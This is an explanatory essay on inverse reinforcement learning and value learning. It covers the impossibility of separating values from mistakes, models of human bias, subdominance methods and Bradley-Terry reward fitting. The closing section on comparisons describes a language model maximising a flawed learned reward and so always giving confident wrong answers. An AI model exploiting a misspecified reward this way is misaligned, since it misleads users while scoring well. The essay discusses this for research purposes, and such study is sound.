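MaxEnt IRL avoids the impossibility result by assuming in advance that the planner follows the exponential formula. This assumption rules out the negated and degenerate accounts, leaving only the ambiguities described in the previous section. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it encodes a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot derive the assumption from observation.

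The entropy principle does not supply the assumption needed to separate values from mistakes, since it leads only to a formula with a fitted weight on each feature. Calling the weighted sum a reward is a further step, because we could equally call it a cost that the drivers perversely seek out. Hardly anyone would object to calling it a reward, but that step also classifies the 9% of trips on the slowest route as random slips and the 66.5% on the fastest as evidence of what drivers want. This classification is much more open to dispute, because people make certain mistakes most of the time.

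The guarantee for copying the drivers' feature counts holds even if we mistake a cost for a reward. The normative assumption starts to matter when a machine maximises the fitted reward to outperform the drivers.

### Human judgement as evidence

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. One natural proposal is to give a machine some of those assumptions.

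A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested starting with obvious cases. That morning the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems enough to rule out any reward function on which they wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject particular reward functions this way, but that a huge number would remain, and that adding enough examples amounts to writing the person's values by hand. The commenter thought each example would rule out many reward functions at once. Neither of them tested this. The example assumes that the commenter doesn't always do the opposite of what they want, since someone who did, and who wanted to be stabbed, would also have made the sandwich. That assumption is very safe, so the real dispute is about how many more assumptions a machine would need and how safe those would be.

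In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to infer each other's preferences, and describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A machine that had learned these assumptions could apply them to anyone. One commenter objected that the assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. People's judgements of each other are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. The commenter added that these judgements can be wrong, and that a machine that merely copied them would copy the errors. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but denied that the problem is insoluble, because researchers can study the brain as well as behaviour.

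In a related proposal, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that human values have a rational structure, which would let a machine infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, if someone wants to be healthy and believes that cycling is good for them, the machine might infer that they value cycling. This could let a machine learn much more from a limited sample. The theorem would still apply, because the claim that a person's values fit together rationally is itself an assumption about the person.

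### Looking inside the person

The theorem is about behaviour, so two people with the same policy could still differ internally. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning cards.

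If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%. It might instead estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it is *below* 50%. Both procedures produce the same action here, but the first suggests that she wants to win and the second that she wants to lose.

The difficulty is knowing what the parts of a procedure mean. A programmer can label a variable "chance of winning", but brain activity has no labels, so someone has to decide which patterns count as beliefs and which as wants. The commenter on Armstrong's proposal predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data are not good enough for this and won't be within ten years, but was still more optimistic about it than about any other approach to value learning.

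Some readers think the theorem treats human preferences as more arbitrary than they are. One reader, Veedrac, pointed out that Armstrong had compared mathematical functions, not physical people. A person who competently pursues good outcomes and one who incompetently pursues bad ones might have brains that work very differently. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation of someone rather than a fact about them, and that people interpret each other this way instinctively because evolution equipped them to model each other. Veedrac compared this to temperature. We can choose whether larger numbers mean hotter or colder, but some things are still objectively hotter than others.

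Veedrac's comparison is a good reason to doubt that preferences are only interpretations, and happiness and suffering do seem to be more than labels. But it does not show that preferences can be inferred from behaviour alone. If preferences are real features of a mind, a machine still needs some account of which features to look for.

### What Shah recommends

Shah's *Value Learning* sequence (2018–19) combines these arguments. Christiano argued that a machine must account for people's mistakes if it is to do better than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it cannot learn both the mistakes and the values from behaviour alone. It could start from a specific model of mistakes, but people are complicated enough that any such model will be wrong, and the sequence reprints Steinhardt and Evans's discussion of the harm a wrong model can do.

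In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Shah lists ways around the impossibility result, each of which adds an assumption. For example, a researcher might assume that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, or accept a model of mistakes that is only slightly wrong. Shah rejects the idea that a machine could solve the problem just by staying uncertain about the reward function. Once it had learned all it could, it would maximise the average of the remaining possible reward functions, which is itself a single reward function.

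Shah also applied the argument to proposals that don't mention mistakes. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, someone suggested first asking people how they want to live while they work out their values, then learning their values only from such lives. Shah restated this as a model of mistakes in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most such models and possibly good enough. But people might, for example, say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting a machine argue with them about what they care about.

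Shah questions the premise that a powerful system must maximise one explicit reward function for all situations, and the sequence does not conclude that safe AI is impossible. The alternatives he lists include systems that try to do what people want and accept correction, systems that follow human norms while carrying out a task, and systems that learn what people want within particular domains. He expects any of them to need continuing human feedback to stay on course. They would also need assumptions about how to interpret that feedback, so the problem of mistakes would remain, but they would not have to get everything right from a fixed record of behaviour.

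Shah's research moved in the same direction. His biography for a later talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment*, describes him as working on ways to specify good behaviour other than reward functions. In a December 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, he discussed why he had originally tried to learn people's biases from data. He agreed with the host's summary that, to do what people are trying to do, a machine must first work out how they are trying to do it.

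## What happens when human error is assumed or learned

Shah tried to learn people's biases from data, but most researchers specify the human model in advance. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists perfect optimality, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality among the common models.

### Assuming that people are noisily rational

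Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for a reward of −1, or waits, for a reward of 0. Finishing by the deadline earns her a further reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

One model fitted to Alice's choices assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh a short delay much more heavily when it starts now than when it starts later. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

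After Alice had waited six days, the noisy-optimal model gave a very high probability that R was too small to justify the work, which would mean that Alice doesn't care about the task. The model that allowed for discounting never gave this a high probability. When Alice did the task, the noisy-optimal model's estimate of R returned roughly to its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour.

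Discounting explains the delay more naturally. Suppose Alice minds work tomorrow half as much as work today, and the reward arrives on a fixed date. Every morning, she would rather work tomorrow than today. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, so she works if the reward still outweighs the effort.

Alice's six days of waiting would support a weaker conclusion under MaxEnt IRL than under Boltzmann rationality. If she cares a lot about the task, MaxEnt IRL predicts that she is about equally likely to finish on any of the nine days, so she has about a one in three chance of waiting at least six days. Boltzmann rationality treats each day as a fresh choice between two nearly equal options, so the chance of six waits in a row is about 1 in 64. But if Alice leaves every task to the last day, and days of delay are one of the features, MaxEnt IRL will fit a positive weight on delay,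 as if she enjoyed finishing late.

The simulation involves one imaginary person, and the better model succeeded because Steinhardt and Evans had included the right bias among the biases it could consider. They also describe a case where predictive accuracy would favour the wrong model. Someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would reduce its accuracy to below 99%.

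Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect that a model with the right goal would also predict the details of the work better, but they point to a contrary precedent in language modelling. Linguists expected models based on the tree structure of sentences to predict the next word best, but simpler models that ignored the trees did better. Steinhardt and Evans also expect most of the available data to consist of short snapshots of many people. A website might record a student reading course notes every evening, for example, but not the exam the student was preparing for.

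### When people have the wrong beliefs

Noise also poorly describes how people act when they are misinformed. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. An IRL method that assumes the person knew this would infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink.

Inferring beliefs and preferences together avoids that mistake but creates a new ambiguity. Suppose the walk costs 1, a drink is worth $u$, and the person thinks the cafe is open with probability $p$. If they follow Boltzmann rationality and go 73% of the time, going must be worth about 1 more than staying at home:

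$$p\,u - 1 = 1$$

This fits someone who is certain the cafe is open and values the drink at 2, but it fits equally well someone who thinks the cafe has a one in ten chance of being open and values the drink at 20. Watching what the person does after reading an "open" sign would distinguish these cases, if they believe the sign.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's whole model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour. Given that uncertainty, it aims to find the range of actions the agent might take when the environment changes. This goal is more modest, and probably more realistic, than recovering one set of beliefs.

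Economists have long derived the exponential choice rule from the observer's missing information instead of from people's mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in these models a person always picks the best option given everything they know. Their choices look random only because the observer sees just part of that information. For example, the 9% of drivers who took the slowest route to the airport may have heard about an accident on the fastest one. A navigation app that treated their choice as a mistake would send them into the traffic jam. Both explanations lead to the same formula, so data on people's choices can't show which one is correct.

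IRL can still be useful at scale. According to Rawat and Rust, Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, caution that a flexible reward function can reflect data errors and unavailable options as well as preferences. If the map doesn't show that a street is closed to traffic, the fitted reward will make drivers appear to dislike that street. Tran and colleagues would accept trips held back from the fitting as a test of prediction, but want interventions, or data with known preferences, before anyone claims to have recovered a reward.

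People can also be wrong about their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by always recommending the viewer's most recent choice. However, no method is guaranteed to recover how strong the viewer's preferences are, because someone who has settled on thrillers may find documentaries almost as good or may hate them.

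Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to assume more to recover those sizes. If the viewer is Boltzmann-rational, and their estimates of their own rewards converge to the truth fast enough, the observer can infer the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each option. Both assumptions exclude people who never learn. If Alice procrastinates over every paper she writes, her average loss does not shrink.

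### Learning the errors from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn how people plan, including their biases. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The researchers can train the network until its policies match those of a demonstrator whose rewards they know. They can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the output matches the demonstrator's behaviour on a new map.

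The impossibility theorem rules out inferring both a demonstrator's rewards and their planning errors from behavior without any assumptions. "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" therefore assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and it tests two further assumptions. In one version, the rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations and must be inferred for the other 1,000. In the other, none of the rewards are known, but the demonstrator is assumed to be close to optimal. This version first trains a neural network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

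The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Some agents discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. Including an optimal agent and a noisy version of each agent, there were 12 demonstrators. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the achievable true reward the plan earned. They also checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved. The table averages both results over the 12 demonstrators.

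| Method | Share of achievable reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn the planner without that start | 2.6% | 69% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But the method that best predicted the actions of each of the 12 demonstrators inferred rewards that were almost worthless. Without the near-optimal start, nothing makes the inferred reward match what the demonstrator wants, as the impossibility theorem implies. Good predictions on new maps are therefore no evidence that the inferred reward is right, though many engineers would find them reassuring.

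Learning the planner lowered performance, because the network only approximates planning. When an exact planner replaced the network, the share of achievable reward on the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98.1%. The exact planner also beat the learned ones on every biased demonstrator that acted without noise, even though it did not account for their biases. With noise it could fail badly, earning only 8.7% on the agent whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise.

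The task may partly explain this result. Shah and colleagues suggest that going to the best square and staying there is nearly optimal, so a method that identifies that square can score highly even if it misjudges most of the rewards. They also used no human data, because they needed to know the true rewards to score the methods.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximate planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. With 5,000 examples of policies paired with known rewards, the network came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, the network learned to interpret gestures in which an arm reached towards a goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards got 82% of the way to the goal on average, against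 90% for a robot trained on the true ones. The method can also cope with a demonstrator who always reaches towards the mirror image of the target, because the error is consistent and the network can learn to reverse it.

This is impressive, but the examples come with correct rewards attached, and new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the examples. When the labelled situations didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that a robot could exploit. For human values, somebody would have to supply the correct rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that an experimenter who collects pairs of behaviours and rewards from real people must already have inferred those rewards. If the experimenter is wrong about people's biases, the labels will be wrong too, and testing against those labels won't reveal the mistake.

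### Building in known biases

A researcher who knows what kind of mistake someone makes can include it in the model of that person's behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that some mistakes, once modelled, reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour would.

In one example, a person crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. A reward of 4 lies beyond a hole, and a smaller reward, worth either 1 or 0, is closer. A rational person takes the detour to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the route what the smaller one is worth. Someone who looks only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so an observer who knows about the short-sightedness can tell the two cases apart.

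A driving simulation gave a similar result. An observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the observer learned about as much as from ruling out two of the four. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer learned almost nothing, because all four reward functions led to much the same driving.

The benefit depends on having the right model. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a short-sighted person's trip to the nearby reward suggests that the distant one isn't much better, even though the person never considered it. In the simulations, this assumption could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping their initial guess.

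The model of human error doesn't have to be exact, though. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another, still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

In simulations of people who each had one bias, almost every bias made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour at one or more strengths, though extreme strengths often made it less informative. I find this the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to keep using IRL, but real people have several biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. The simulations don't show whether a model that gets two biases right and omits a third would still help.

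### Trying to do without a model of error

Ziebart, who introduced MaxEnt IRL, has since worked on a method that doesn't explain people's mistakes. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that modelling how people produce their behaviour is harder than imitating it. They cite the impossibility theorem and Shah and colleagues' difficulties in support.

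One method looks for behaviour that does at least as well as every demonstration on every item in a list of things to minimise, such as travel time and left turns. If a machine's route takes less time and has fewer left turns than a driver's, it is better for that driver however they weigh time against turns. This holds even if the driver chose badly or different drivers have different weights.

No single route may beat all the demonstrations, so the method minimises a penalty called subdominance. For a machine with cost $c_k$ on item $k$ and a demonstration with cost $d_k$, one version of the penalty is

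$$\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \alpha_k(c_k - d_k) + 1\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets how much item $k$ matters. Suppose each $\alpha_k$ is 1 and the machine's route takes 19 minutes with two left turns. Compared with a driver who took 20 minutes and made three left turns, the penalty is 0, since the machine wins by 1 on both items. Compared with a driver who took 25 minutes but made only one left turn, the penalty is 2, all of it from the turns. Clumsy demonstrations are easy to beat by the required margin, so they have little influence on the result. In MaxEnt IRL, by contrast, they pull the averages towards bad behaviour.

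The researchers tested the method on recordings of 20 people moving a cursor to a target. It beat 78% of the held-out demonstrations on all six listed costs, while the best path under the costs fitted by MaxEnt IRL beat 50% of them. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the MaxEnt IRL figure only to 72%.

These are real human data, but the costs were squared distances, speeds and accelerations, and it is fairly safe to assume that people pointing at a target want less of each. The guarantee holds only if the list contains everything that matters and people want less of every item on it. A machine that beats drivers on time and turns might take them away from a bakery they like and still be strictly better by its own measure. Assuming that drivers dislike longer trips also sets the sign of that preference by hand, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour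 cannot determine the sign. Few people would object to such assumptions for cursor movements, but writing the list for a person's life would be most of the work.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* extends the idea by training a policy directly, without a reward function. Some of its experiments use learned cost features instead of ones chosen by engineers. The guarantee still covers only people whose standards depend on the listed features in the assumed direction.

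*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the error model with a limit on the size of the error. Someone specifies how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best policy. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding a demonstrator can only narrow the set.

The driver who misreads the harbour road sign takes the worse road 70% of the time, so the true shortfall is 0.7. A declared limit of 0.5 would exclude the true reward function. A limit of 0.7 keeps it, but also keeps the opposite reward function, under which the driver falls short by only 0.3. If a second driver takes the harbour road 90% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.1, this rules out any reward function that puts the ring road more than about 0.11 ahead. The method works well here only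 because someone already knew which driver to trust.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers instead of demonstrating a good one. They commonly interpret the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the MaxEnt formula for a choice between two paths. Developers fit a reward function to many such comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

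Comparisons avoid some of the problems with demonstrations. A rater doesn't have to plan or carry out anything, so procrastination and clumsiness matter less, and someone who can't write a good proof may still recognise one. Because the reward applies to a whole answer, no discount factor is needed.

Errors of judgement remain in the fitted reward. If raters don't check the facts, and so prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 70% of the time, a language model that maximises that reward will always give the wrong answer, just as the planner in the harbour road example always took the ring road.

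Pooling raters' choices can also hide disagreement. If half of the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the model fits equal rewards to A and B, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

Kim and colleagues note that the people who supervise language models are imperfect and differ from one another. They prove that a ranking method based on a version of the Bradley-Terry model can retain a fixed error on some data sets, even when their own method's error is arbitrarily small. The same holds for a version of MaxEnt IRL that gives each demonstrator a separate noise level. They constructed these data sets for the proofs, so the results don't show how often this happens with real raters. Their method outperformed the baselines in an experiment on fine-tuning a language model, but it relies on declared limits that ordinary comparison data don't include.
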